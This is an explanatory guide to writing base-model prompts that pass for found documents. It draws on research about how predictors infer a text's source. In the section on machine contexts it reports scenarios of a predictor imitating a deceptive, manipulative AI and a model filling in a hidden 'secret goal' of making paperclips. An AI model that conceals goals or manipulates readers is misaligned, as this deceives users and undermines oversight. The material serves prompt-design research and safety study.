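# Writing prompts that read as natural documents, so that a language model does not infer it is being queried

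## What a predictor infers from its prompt, and why a machine context matters

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. In the first stage of building one, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents (books, news articles, code, forum threads) and adjust its internal parameters so that it gives more probability to the text that came next in each. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call a model that has only been pre-trained a base model. The assistants that most people know, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have had further training.

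A base model continues text rather than answering requests, so people use one by giving it the opening of a document, called the prompt, and letting it write the rest. The result is useful when the document that the prompt appears to open would contain what the person wants. A prompt written to query a model tends to look like one, and a model trained on many such prompts may continue it with more text of the same kind or with a machine's reply. One remedy is to write the prompt so that it passes for a found document, a text that someone could have collected from the world and that nobody wrote to query a model.

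Predicting the next word takes more than a feel for phrasing. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked multiplication, 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it can multiply. They also had the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a short story in which David, who has been quietly pursuing the same job as his former colleague Linda, gives her a lukewarm reference. Such a story comes out right only if something in the model tracks what David wants, what Linda does not know, and what sort of author is telling it.

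For prompts, the author matters most. Few texts state who wrote them, where, in what year and for whom, yet all of these affect what comes next. "The patient was bled twice" is likely to be followed by different text in a case note of 1790 than in a historical novel. A good predictor (a model considered only as estimating what text follows) has to infer the source from the words it has.

### The prompt as evidence about a source

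Write x for the prompt, c for a continuation, and s for a possible source of the text. The output of an ideal predictor is then a weighted average over sources:

P(c | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(c | s, x), where P(s | x) is proportional to P(s) · P(x | s).

The formula weights each source by how common it is and how likely it was to produce exactly this prompt. Each source then contributes the continuation it would have written, in proportion to its weight. The formula specifies only what the output should be if the predictions are good, and a real network need not compute the sum step by step.

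The developer of *ohara-base-d12*, a small base model that took about three hours to train, warns that it may continue the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" with an unrelated encyclopedia article. Encyclopedias are one of the places where the question occurs, so this is not necessarily a malfunction, though it looks like one to anyone who expected an answer. The table compares three possible sources of the question, using invented percentages, and shows the effect of adding a second sentence, "Answer in three short paragraphs."

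| Possible source | Likely continuation | Weight after the question alone | Weight after the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's encyclopedia | A paragraph on scattered sunlight, then another heading | 50% | 2% |
| School worksheet | Question 2 | 40% | 28% |
| Log of messages to a chatbot | An assistant's reply, or the next message | 10% | 70% |

The last column assumes that the added sentence follows the question once in 10,000 encyclopedias, once in 500 worksheets and once in 50 chatbot logs. The new weights are the old weights multiplied by these rates, then rescaled to sum to one. The writer meant the sentence as an instruction about length, but to a predictor it is mainly evidence about where the text came from. Adding it changes the chatbot log from the least likely source to the most likely.

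The chatbot log is an example of a machine context, where the text is a query to a model or a model's output rather than a document that a person wrote for other readers.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of this kind of inference. It starts from an older thought experiment in which a predictor forecasts what a security camera pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera shows the same image as if nothing had happened. To forecast that image accurately, the predictor must therefore model both the world and the camera, and its forecasts are about the image rather than the diamond itself.

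Hubinger and colleagues argue that language models have the equivalent of a camera, which is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write about some events on the internet, and a developer's software collects some of those pages, filters them and splits them into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles. The model can only predict what could pass through this process. A literal camera would supply dates by recording events in order, but a language model has to estimate the date of a text, along with other hidden quantities.

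Conditioning means giving a predictor some text and sampling what it expects to follow. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish conditioning on a fact, such as an article having appeared in the *New York Times*, from conditioning on an observation, such as the words "New York Times" at the head of a page. A prompt can supply only the latter, which is called an observation conditional. Many pages carry those words without coming from the newspaper. Even if developers attached web addresses and dates to every training document, the address would still be an observation, and someone could have faked or mislabelled it. A prompt writer can make a fact probable to the predictor only by supplying observations that the fact would explain better than the alternatives do.

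A predictor's inferences from an observation also depend on its background information. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on the news that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it also had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might treat an earthquake as a more likely cause. Because the same words can lead to different inferences, a prompt that seems innocent to its author may still reveal the query to a model with more background information.

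Hubinger and colleagues offer this picture as a plausible description of current models and list several alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent with its own aims. They argue against the popular simplification that the model imitates only a single author, because what a person writes depends on their surroundings. The practical worry about prompts requires only that the continuation shifts when the text looks more like a query. A loose collection of heuristics could also produce that shift, without a full model of the world.

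### What goes wrong in a machine context

Hubinger and colleagues thought it very likely that training data already contained machine contexts, in the form of prompted outputs of models. Once a predictor assigns most of its probability to such a context, its continuation can go wrong in several ways, some potentially much more harmful than others.

The mildest consequence is that the model goes on writing the prompt. Suppose the prompt announces a complete and correct proof of a famous open conjecture, by a leading mathematician. People type such lines into language models more often than real pages contain them. If the model infers that it is reading a prompt, the natural next sentence is another specification, such as that the proof should define its terms and run to no more than two pages. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as predicting what people would write if they wrote a longer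 prompt. They note that it can happen even to a model that predicts only what might appear on the internet, because the internet has collections of prompts, and an odd request may be most likely to appear in one of them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, does not remove the problem, since somebody still has to prompt the fine-tuned model.

A second failure is that the predictor infers that an AI system wrote the text and continues as that system would. Hubinger and colleagues may have observed this in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. Asked for an article under the heading "The future of AI", the model wrote several bland paragraphs on jobs and misuse. When they then added "This article was written by", it continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the heading, before any of the paragraphs, it continued with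 the name Sophia. The paragraphs may have made the model assign a higher probability to a machine author. Another possible explanation, which Hubinger and colleagues also mention, is that a byline at the very end is more typical of machine-written pages. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single article, the same prompts later gave different outputs, and the model had already been trained to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

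The argument that the problem will grow is stronger than the anecdote. As AI systems write more of the internet, the prior probability of a machine author rises for every text. As the systems improve, high quality also becomes evidence of a machine author. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of chess, where a record of an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a program by 2022. A prompt writer who tries to get outstanding work by describing it as outstanding also pushes the predictor toward inferring a machine author.

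In everyday use, the problem is that the text comes from the wrong author. Someone who wants to know how a ward nurse in the 1970s would have described a night shift gets an assistant's imitation instead. Hubinger and colleagues describe a much worse risk. They regard human writers, even unusual ones, as fairly safe to imitate, but say that nobody can assume this of AI systems, some of which may have goals that differ from their users'. Their main example is a prompt that shows a complete solution to the AI alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) appearing one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one that fast, so the predictor has to weigh that possibility against other unlikely explanations, including that a deceptive, highly capable AI wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. If the predictor treats that explanation as the most probable,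 its output is its best guess at a manipulative document.

One objection is that no such AI exists in the training data. But a predictor doesn't need examples to assign some probability to such systems existing now or in the future, and an improbable prompt raises that probability. Another objection is that a model of ordinary ability cannot write what a superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues accept this but think it doesn't matter, because it would be foolish to take advice from a human researcher earnestly imitating a malign superintelligence, even though the researcher isn't one. They add that predicting the future is safe only if dangerous AI systems are unlikely to exist in it, which is when the method is least needed.

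All of this is reasoning about models more capable than those of 2023. A later observation supports one step in the argument, that models have stock AI characters to draw on and that some are unpleasant. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private reasoning passage for Claude Opus 4, saying roughly that it should not reveal its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in making paperclips, the standard example in discussions of AI takeover. They find it very implausible that later training had rewarded that goal, and conclude that the model probably took it from depictions of AI in its pre-training text. A prompt that leads a predictor to infer that an AI wrote the text may also lead it to draw on some of those depictions.

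The strangest of the failures occurs when the predictor infers that it wrote the text itself. This can happen easily, because software produces long outputs by adding each new token to the prompt, so after a page or two most of the prompt is text the model generated. It can also happen with text that a person wrote, if the model's own authorship is a good explanation for it. The model is then predicting its own output, so whatever it outputs counts as a correct prediction.

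Let p be the continuation probabilities under all outside sources, q the model's own output probabilities, and w the weight the model puts on having written the text itself. A consistent prediction satisfies q = (1 − w)p + wq. For any w below one, the only exact solution is q = p, which is the answer the user wanted. But if q departs from p, the two sides differ by only (1 − w)(q − p), which is a hundredth of the error at w = 0.99 and zero at w = 1. The constraint from outside sources therefore weakens as w rises, so the failure need not be sudden. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it becomes very hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do.

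They nevertheless class both the longer prompt and the self-prediction as problems of usefulness. A model that writes more prompt, or predicts its own output, is not useful, so companies that want to sell language models have to fix it whether or not they care about safety. They worry more about two related problems that they think companies have no such commercial incentive to fix. The first is the imitation of AI systems, since a text from an untrustworthy AI can be fluent, competent and exactly what the customer asked for. The second is a predictor that takes into account how its own forecasts change the world. If investors trade on a model's forecast that a share price will fall, their selling can make the forecast true. A model that searches for such self-confirming forecasts is in effect choosing outcomes, with accuracy as its only standard. This goes beyond treating a text as its own,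 but in both cases the predictor is part of what it predicts.

### Two responses

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to deal with a predictor that might recognise a prompt. One is to keep it from detecting that it is being prompted. The other is to accept that it can detect this, and aim for a model that still predicts what its camera would most likely show if the prompt were a real observation. They describe two similar options for self-prediction. One can keep the model from detecting that it wrote the text, or have it predict the most likely continuation of any text as though the text had appeared on the internet, whatever its actual source.

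The paper expresses doubt that the first approach can work in the end, and more hope for the second. But the second depends on how a model generalises from its training, which someone who downloads a finished base model did not control. That person does control the text, so the task from here on is the first approach, writing a prompt that gives the predictor no good reason to put its weight on a machine context.

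### Base models and assistants

Writing prompts that read as natural documents makes sense for base models and much less for assistants. In post-training, developers turn a base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjusting its parameters to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model can already play this part to some extent before post-training. An early method from 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question and let the model continue. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter public account of the same idea, describes the Assistant at that stage as pure roleplay. This roleplay is also conditioning in the sense above, with a prompt that makes the machine context obvious.

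Post-training then builds that context in. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, in training and often again in the instructions that precede a conversation, so a prompt writer has little left to hide. They have good reason to tell it. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a predictor imitating a helpful human would claim to be human if a user asked, which would be false of the system the user is talking to, even though it accurately predicts the human's answer. They suggest patches, such as predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or using a second model to rewrite the first one's answers, but admit that these may be odd enough to bring back the problem of predicting AI systems. It remains an open question whether a post-trained model is still a predictor underneath. Marks and colleagues think that the picture largely carries over, with the Assistant as a character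 the model continues to simulate, but they are unsure how complete this account is.

Access to base models has changed since the early work on them. OpenAI once sold several through a plain text-completion service. In *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023), OpenAI announced that it would replace its older completion models, including the original davinci, with babbage-002 and davinci-002 in January 2024. It also said it had no plans to release new models through that service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page then set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both replacements, and a later list of the company's upcoming shutdowns no longer includes either.

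Most of the base models that people can still use in 2026 have to be downloaded as weights, the file of parameters that makes up a trained model. DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. *Ling-2.6-1T-base* has a trillion, and its developers say it is not an assistant. Few people own the hardware to run models of that size, but there are smaller ones. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base* has 2.6 billion parameters, and basecompute's *Qwen3.5-2B-Base*, a build of a Qwen model for Apple computers, is a 1.3-gigabyte file.

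The word "base" can mean different things. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* was saved after 10 trillion tokens of pre-training, and its developers say that it contains no instruction data. They also offer a model called Base from the same training run, which went on to 17 trillion tokens and through additional phases known as mid-training, but they do not make the same claim about it. This difference could matter more to a prompt writer than the parameter count, because a model that has seen many formatted requests and replies starts out giving more weight to a machine context, which a prompt disguised as a natural document then has to overcome. Even a model trained without instruction data gives that context some weight, since ordinary web pages now carry a good deal of text by and to language models.

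## Removing the marks of the interface: chat templates, role labels and odd formatting

Chat software adds much of what identifies a prompt as a query. When a person types a question into a chat window, the program puts it inside a longer string that the model receives but the person doesn't see. Someone who wants a base model to continue a document has to bypass that program and also drop the habits people pick up from using it.

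### What the model receives

The code that builds the longer string is called a chat template. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it turns a list of messages, each with a role, into a sequence of tokens that a model can continue. All stages of post-training use this format, but a base model doesn't need a template.

The table lists the parts of the string for a short exchange with a Qwen2.5 assistant. It follows the template in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), describes the markers in words and omits line breaks.

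| Piece of the string, in order | Who supplied it | How the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for the start of a message | Template | One special token |
| The word "system" | Template | Ordinary text |
| "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | Template | Ordinary text |
| Marker for the end of a message, then one for the start of the next | Template | Two special tokens |
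| The word "user" | Template | Ordinary text |
| "Why is the sky blue?" | The person | Ordinary text |
| End marker, then start marker | Template | Two special tokens |
| The word "assistant" | Template | Ordinary text |
| "Air scatters blue light more than red." | The model | Ordinary text, then an end marker |

The person wrote five words of this. Other templates add different text. For example, the Llama 3.1 template inserts a line with the month the model's knowledge ends and another with today's date. The Qwen3 template has no introductory message, but it starts the reply with an empty pair of markers where the model's private reasoning would go.

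A special token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that stands for a whole marker. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would normally break the start marker into several fragments. The developer reserves a single entry for the marker so that it reaches the model as one unit that ordinary writing can't produce by accident. In the Qwen template, the role labels "user" and "assistant" are plain words rather than special tokens, and only their position next to a marker makes them labels.

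These markers rarely appear outside conversations with a model. The main exceptions are software manuals and code, where programming text surrounds them. Once a base model has trained on some chat transcripts, a single marker can therefore outweigh everything else in the prompt.

A given marker may also have appeared rarely or never in a base model's training data. The numbers that represent a token start out random and become useful only if the token occurs in training. If it never did, the model's response is close to arbitrary, and it may ignore the marker, repeat itself or produce unrelated text. If the software instead treats the marker as plain text, the model receives familiar fragments that look like markup, and computer code becomes a likely continuation. A strange output in either case doesn't show that the model has inferred a machine context.

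A writer can keep the chat template out of a prompt by sending plain text through a completion function and never through a chat function, which adds the template without showing it. The start-of-text token should usually stay, because many developers put one before every training document, and without it a prompt looks like the middle of a document. Software often adds this token automatically, so a writer who also types it in may end up with two.

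*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured how much a template changes the way models describe themselves. The study used eight pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, none larger than 9 billion parameters. Each base model received plain text, and each post-trained model received the same prompts with and without its template. Every model answered each of the forty prompts ten times per condition, for 9,600 outputs in all, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them. The table gives the results for the ten prompts that invited a model to talk about itself.

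| Condition | Outputs with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" | Outputs that claim feelings or experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained, with template | 53% | 1% |
| Post-trained, without template | 36% | 15% |
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |

The template raised the disclaimer rate in all eight post-trained models. But a lower rate without it doesn't mean that a model treats the text as a human document. When Maczan asked Gemma 2 9B what it feels like to be itself, without using the template, the model wrote about a river of data flowing through it and said that people call it AI. It was still writing as a machine, in a more literary style. The study also didn't test a base model with the template, which would show what the markers do without post-training.

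A further experiment suggests that removing the markers is not enough. In three of the post-trained models, Maczan found a direction in the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) that accompanies disclaimers. Adding this direction without any template raised Llama 3.1 8B's disclaimer rate from 33% to 53%, about the same as with the template. If the markers work by putting a model into a certain internal state, other features of a prompt might produce the same state. Adding a random direction of the same size, as a control, should have had little effect. That held for Llama and Gemma, but Qwen's rate fell by 25 percentage points, which Maczan could not explain.

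### Weaker cues

A cue is any feature of a prompt that is more likely in a machine context than in a found document. Its strength is the ratio of those two probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio. When cues are independent, their ratios multiply. Suppose a predictor starts with odds of 1 to 99 in favour of a machine context, and the prompt contains a "Human:" label (ratio 20), numbered instructions (5) and an unfilled placeholder (4). The odds become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. Removing only the label leaves odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%, still far above the initial 1%. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them usually overstates the total because real cues tend to occur together, but several weak cues can still shift the odds as much as one strong cue.

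In the next table, a writer wants a retired nurse's account of a night shift.

| Cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | "Human: What was a night shift like?" | "INTERVIEWER: And nights? What were they like?" |
| Numbered instructions | "1. Describe the ward. 2. Mention the ward sister. 3. Use short sentences." | "There were twenty-eight beds. Sister did her round at ten." |
| Assigned expertise | "You are an expert nurse with thirty years of experience." | "Maureen Hale nursed at the Infirmary from 1961 until she retired in 1991." |
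| Delimiter and placeholder | "=== TEXT === (NAME) remembers her first night." | "Mrs Hale remembers her first night." |
| Stacked examples | Three numbered examples, each with one question and a two-line answer | Three letters from retired nurses, all of different lengths |
| Trailing space | "The first thing we did was", followed by a space | The same words, with no space after "was" |
| Abrupt opening | "The lights went down at nine." as the first line | A title, a byline and a paragraph about the hospital, then the same line |

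Speaker labels are common in found documents, including plays, court transcripts and published interviews, but the word "Human:" is a problem. People rarely need to identify each other as human, so the label implies that the other speaker isn't one. "AI:" is more explicit, and "User:" is no better because it also comes from chat software. A surname, an initial or the "Q." and "A." of a deposition usually works.

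The wording inside a speech can also be a cue. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares how often certain phrases occur in two pre-training corpora and two collections of post-training data. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. Its rate was 0.28 in the other pre-training corpus, against 2,664 and 4,907 on the same scale in the post-training data. Where a speaker denies having something, "time" was three to four times as common as "access" in the pre-training text, while "access" was roughly seven to nine times as common as "time" in the post-training text. A base model hasn't trained on those post-training collections, but the same phrases appear in its training data wherever that includes chatbot replies people have posted. A clerk who says he has no access to the file may therefore sound a little more like an assistant than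 one who says he has no time to look for it.

Numbered instructions also appear naturally in recipes and exam papers. They become a cue that the model is being queried when they describe the text that should come next. The writer can usually follow such an instruction in the prompt instead of stating it, for example by writing the opening in short sentences if the continuation should have them. *preface to simulacra and simulators* relays an example from the writer janus, in which GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of Python's sorting function in an online tutorial. A sorted list would naturally come next in such a tutorial, so the choice of document matters as well as its formatting.

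"You are an expert" is a problem because it addresses the author of the continuation, which a found document would have no reason to do, and because it assigns that author an identity. An author's note or an introductory line gives the model similar evidence in the third person, and readers are used to seeing it there.

Delimiters are rows of symbols that separate the parts of a prompt, and placeholders are slots such as "NAME" that a program or a person was supposed to fill. Both make a prompt easier to maintain. Real documents have their own separators, such as chapter headings and rows of asterisks between scenes. Real forms have blanks, but few finished articles contain a slot for their subject's name. Unfilled slots often remain when a writer builds many prompts from one pattern, and reading the final string as well as the pattern helps catch them.

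Few-shot prompting, which shows a model several questions with answers and then a new question, is harder to give up because it reliably controls the form of the output. But the model can infer that it is being queried when the examples all have the same label, length and layout, and nothing explains why they were collected. A writer who needs a pattern can use the form of a glossary, quiz book or letters page, since these have a reason to repeat a form and their entries vary.

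A trailing space worsens the model's prediction because of how the prompt is tokenized. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " check", including the space, is a single token. If a prompt ends in a space, that space usually becomes a separate token, and the model has to continue with "check" alone, a sequence that training text seldom contains. The trailing space is also weak evidence that someone was typing into a box and stopped, since a document cut at a word boundary would not normally end that way.

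An abrupt opening is easy to miss because the prompt itself may look natural. Pages collected from the web tend to include some surrounding text, such as a title, a menu or the end of another story. A prompt that begins directly with its subject lacks this text, so the model has less evidence for any particular human source. If surrounding text is added, any date or publication it names has to fit the rest of the prompt.

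### How far formatting alone moves the output

Changing a prompt's formatting can greatly affect a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so a layout that works with one base model needs to be tested again on the next.

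The chat template can itself lower accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared prompts with and without the model's own template on 200 mathematics questions, with one worked example in each prompt. Adding the template to the same content lowered accuracy for all six models, typically by a substantial amount.

These results show that models respond to form as well as content, but they give little evidence about why. A template might lower a score because the model infers a different source, or because the worked example fits badly inside a message. The prompts in both studies were also test questions, which would look artificial in any format. The results are a reason to take care with small details, but they don't show that any particular detail leads a model to infer it is being queried.

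### The dialogue prompt of 2021

Anthropic's 2021 prompt with fourteen sample conversations contains nearly all of these cues. The full text is in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The prompt opens with an introduction to "a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant" and then lists the assistant's qualities, including politeness, honesty and humility about what it knows. The conversations follow, separated by rows of dashes, with each turn labeled "Human" or "Assistant".

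In the conversations, the assistant often sounds like a well-read friend. When someone asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Wikipedia because its memory is hazy. It quotes a Yeats poem under a slightly wrong title and admits it may have misremembered the text. In the longest conversation, it helps a person work out how to feel about a friend's parenting. Software in 2021 didn't talk like this, so people had to write what such an assistant might say.

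nostalgebraist (2025) starts from this in *the void*, an essay on where the assistant character came from, and argues that the prompt was a document without a real-world counterpart. A base model can continue a nurse's memoir because nurses have written memoirs, but in 2021 there were no transcripts of a capable, general-purpose AI assistant for it to draw on. The list of qualities specified very little of the assistant's character, so the model had to make up the rest.

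A commenter on *the void* draws a comparison with a writer who has to play a "xyzzy", an alien with a fair amount of background information. The writer may know about the xyzzys' planet and evolution but still have no idea what one would say about its favourite video games. The writer can only invent an answer and stay consistent with it.

The prompt did what it was meant to do, which was to produce an assistant. A document with no real-world counterpart can still be useful when it doesn't matter whether the model recognises it as invented. But the prompt would have been a poor disguise even in 2021. The two plausible sources for such a text were speculative fiction and a prompt written by AI researchers, and the opening list of virtues fits the second better.

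Another reply to the essay says that there is less of a void now that companies write detailed specifications of how their assistants should behave. In a further reply, janus argues that earlier language models strongly influence later ones through the text they add to training corpora, more than any particular discussion of AI does. Countless real transcripts between a "Human" and an "Assistant" now exist, nearly all involving a machine, so these labels are probably a much stronger cue that a model is being queried than they were when Anthropic first used them.

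### How little prompting makes an assistant

A short template around a single instruction can be enough to make a base model answer like an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used such a template as its baseline and found that it consistently drew responses from base models. Its own method, URIAL, adds a general introduction and a few fixed examples with restyled answers. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that formatting may affect how easily a base model begins to follow instructions. It also uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, to test whether following the instruction is the most likely continuation at each point. A single random sample can't show this, because the model may have assigned it a low probability.

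A model can answer helpfully without speaking as a machine. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with openings in which an unspecified speaker describes itself. It took a direction associated with the Assistant from the activations of each post-trained version, added it to the base model at several strengths, and generated 400 completions for each opening at each strength. With the direction added, the speakers tended to be helpful kinds of people and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose less often. The paper concludes that the Assistant's association with being an AI came mostly from post-training. A prompt that calls for a patient, knowledgeable voice may therefore produce a human one, at least with models of that generation.

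Maczan's results for base models are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how strongly an output refers to the model itself, base models averaged 0.72 on prompts that invited self-description, such as a request to describe the computation behind the current response. They averaged 0.04 when the prompt let them generate anything, and almost zero on factual questions. Without a template, whether the model writes as a machine seems to depend on the content of the question. The 12% disclaimer rate comes from the prompts that made a machine speaker most likely, so the rate for an ordinary document is probably lower.

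The forum post *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* describes an informal test of a more recent base model, DeepSeek's V3.1. The prompt was a single opening line announcing a conversation between a human and an assistant called Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. The model generated 50 completions for each name, each up to 2,000 tokens long.

In most of the coherent runs, the model began by filling in details about the assistant. It often continued the name, turning "Claude-5." into "Claude-5.3" by treating the full stop at the end of the prompt as a decimal point. It then introduced the assistant, sometimes in the style of a press release and sometimes in that of a casual internet user. One introduction described GPT-5 as an AI language model developed by OpenAI, and the character then gave the usual denial of having feelings. Another set the conversation in Boston in the summer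 of 2017, and GPT-5 claimed to be conscious.

The test shows that one sentence can be enough to make the model simulate a commercial chatbot, but it can't show how readily the model does so unprompted, because the sentence named the product. A comparison with an unnamed assistant, or with two people, would have helped. Many runs were incoherent, and some turned into stories or excerpts from papers about AI, which the author set aside. The author also picked the published examples by hand and gave no count for each type. A language model judged whether each simulated assistant was well behaved, but the author ignored its judgements because they were so unreliable.

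In several runs, the speaker in the human's place was clearly another language model. In a conversation with Grok-5, for instance, that speaker answered a question about its favourite thing with "As a large language model". The opening line had introduced the speaker as human, but "Human" is only a label in transcripts with an AI, and a model may predict machine-written text under it as well as human text.

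## Choosing a document in which the answer would appear without being asked for

Even a prompt without templates, labels or stray symbols can look like a query, because the request itself is a cue. People seldom write "Describe yourself and your situation in concrete detail" to each other, even though it is ordinary English. One experiment suggests that a base model can infer a lot from such a request.

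### The request as a cue

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, measures what language models can work out about themselves and their circumstances. Most of its questions are multiple choice, but in one task the model writes at length about what it is and the situation it is in. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher who worked on the dataset, describes the result for GPT-4's base model in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The prompts did not mention AI. The longer version contained questions about who the model was, how it had come to be in its current situation and whether there had been stages along the way. Of 20 answers, 15 discussed AI.

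Evans had expected the model to answer as a person. GPT-3.5 sometimes did, for instance claiming to be Bob, a programmer in Chicago, and some of GPT-4's answers were similar. In others, GPT-4 called itself a neural network or an AI, wrote mostly about AI, perhaps as a person, or produced code for a language model. The answers were often incoherent, and the count includes every answer that discussed AI, whether or not the speaker claimed to be one. With only 20 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%.

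The stronger interpretation of this is that training gave the model some general knowledge that it is an AI, which it used to answer the question. Evans thinks it more likely that the questions are typical of exchanges between people and AI systems, so a model predicting the next text writes what an AI would write. Models also sometimes answered as humans, which fits this explanation. They treated the questions as a college exercise in which students introduce themselves and report how the term is going. Evans also concedes that the wording contains faint clues, and a question about the stages that led to one's present situation suits a trained system better than a student.

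The model's training data ended in 2021, when few exchanges with an AI existed outside science fiction and discussions of the Turing test. His explanation can still hold, because a prompt can make even a very rare source probable. If one document in 100,000 were an exchange with an AI, the prompt would have to be about 300,000 times more likely in such exchanges than elsewhere for the probability of that source to reach 75%. Across a hundred words, roughly the length Evans mentions, this takes an average advantage of only 13% per word, because the advantages multiply. The starting figure is invented, and a real model won't weigh every word correctly, but the calculation shows why a long request can be recognizable as one even if nothing in it is conspicuous.

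If the model talks about AI only because the questions resemble those that people put to AI systems, a writer can fix the problem by changing the questions or their setting. If the model uses knowledge of itself, a new setting may not help. A fair test would be to put the same questions under the heading of a college course's introductions page, where talk of AI should nearly disappear if the resemblance is the cause.

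In either case, the request moved the model toward a machine context even without formatting cues. People who ask each other for something usually have a reason and some shared history, so they leave out what the other person can fill in. Someone prompting a model has no shared history with it, so they spell out the topic, the level of detail and often the format. Some natural documents do contain requests, such as exam papers and letters to advice columns, but there the reader can see who is asking and why. A prompt writer can copy one of those settings or choose a document that would contain the wanted text without anyone requesting it.

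### Working back from the output

People who used GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI opened to outside users in 2020, developed this second option largely by trial and error. They stopped describing the text they wanted and tried to imagine how it would begin if somebody had already written it. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) justified the approach in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. A model trained on human writing approximates how people write, they argued, so the writer should look for a prompt that a person would naturally continue with the desired result.

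The writer first decides what the output should contain, then identifies an existing kind of document that contains it, and finally writes that document from its beginning to the point where the output would start. The table gives some examples.

| Wanted output | A document that contains it | Where the prompt stops |
|---|---|---|
| An English version of a French letter | A bilingual edition of someone's correspondence | After the French text and the heading "Translation" |
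| A plain summary of a medical study | A patients' newsletter that covers new research | After the study's title and a sentence on who ran it |
| Objections to an argument | A referee's report to a journal editor | After the paragraph that summarises the manuscript |
| Titles for surreal paintings | An exhibition catalogue | After the third entry |
| The cause of a machine's failure | An engineer's investigation report | After the findings, before the analysis |

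The second step takes the most judgement, because the model must recognise the document, and the document must be likely to contain a good version of the output. The chance of success is roughly the product of these two probabilities. If a model recognises a forum thread 90% of the time, but only 20% of forum replies are good, the prompt succeeds 18% of the time. If the model recognises a technical report 60% of the time, and 70% of such reports contain a good answer, the prompt succeeds 42% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out good answers from unintended sources, but the example shows why the most familiar kind of document isn't always the best choice.

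Ruling out other documents matters as much as suggesting the right one, because every plausible source contributes to the output. Reynolds and McDonell use the example of "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is another French sentence, since nothing in the prompt marks the end of the passage. Adding a line break after the sentence helps, as does changing "French" to "this French sentence" in the instruction. Quotation marks around the sentence help further, but a French passage can contain quotation marks too. The most reliable fix is a layout in which an English translation is the only reasonable continuation.

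Early users of GPT-3 had the same trouble with literary parodies. The model would start one, then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Writing the first two or three sentences of the parody usually fixed this. To get a summary that a child could follow, they wrote a prompt in which a parent says their second grader asked what a passage meant. The parent's explanation then follows naturally, at about the right level.

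A familiar situation can also replace a list of instructions. Reynolds and McDonell warn that listing the qualities of a discussion, such as thoroughness, simplicity and the correction of mistakes, may produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker always finds the other wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. They recommend a conversation between a teacher and a student, where readers already expect patience and correction.

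Some of these early prompts show how easily a title can reintroduce a machine context. One user titled a page "Transformer AI poetry" and described it as classics rewritten by an artificial intelligence. GPT-3 wrote the poems, but because the title made an article about AI a likely source, it went on to explain neural networks and present well-known researchers arguing that such systems would never be creative.

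The stopping point also affects how well a model can reason. If the first word after the prompt must be the verdict, the model has to reach it in a single pass through its network. Reynolds and McDonell add that any reasoning written afterwards can only justify what the model has already chosen. An investigator's report, which goes through the evidence first, is therefore a better choice than a newspaper story that opens with the cause of a crash. Similarly, the writer should not put a favoured answer in the setup, because the model will probably elaborate on it and the writer will learn nothing from the result.

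Early users checked a prompt by imagining that it had arrived by email from a stranger with no explanation. If the recipient would take it for spam, a joke or a puzzle, the model may too. Any detail without a purpose is also suspect, since writers usually leave out things that have no bearing on what follows.

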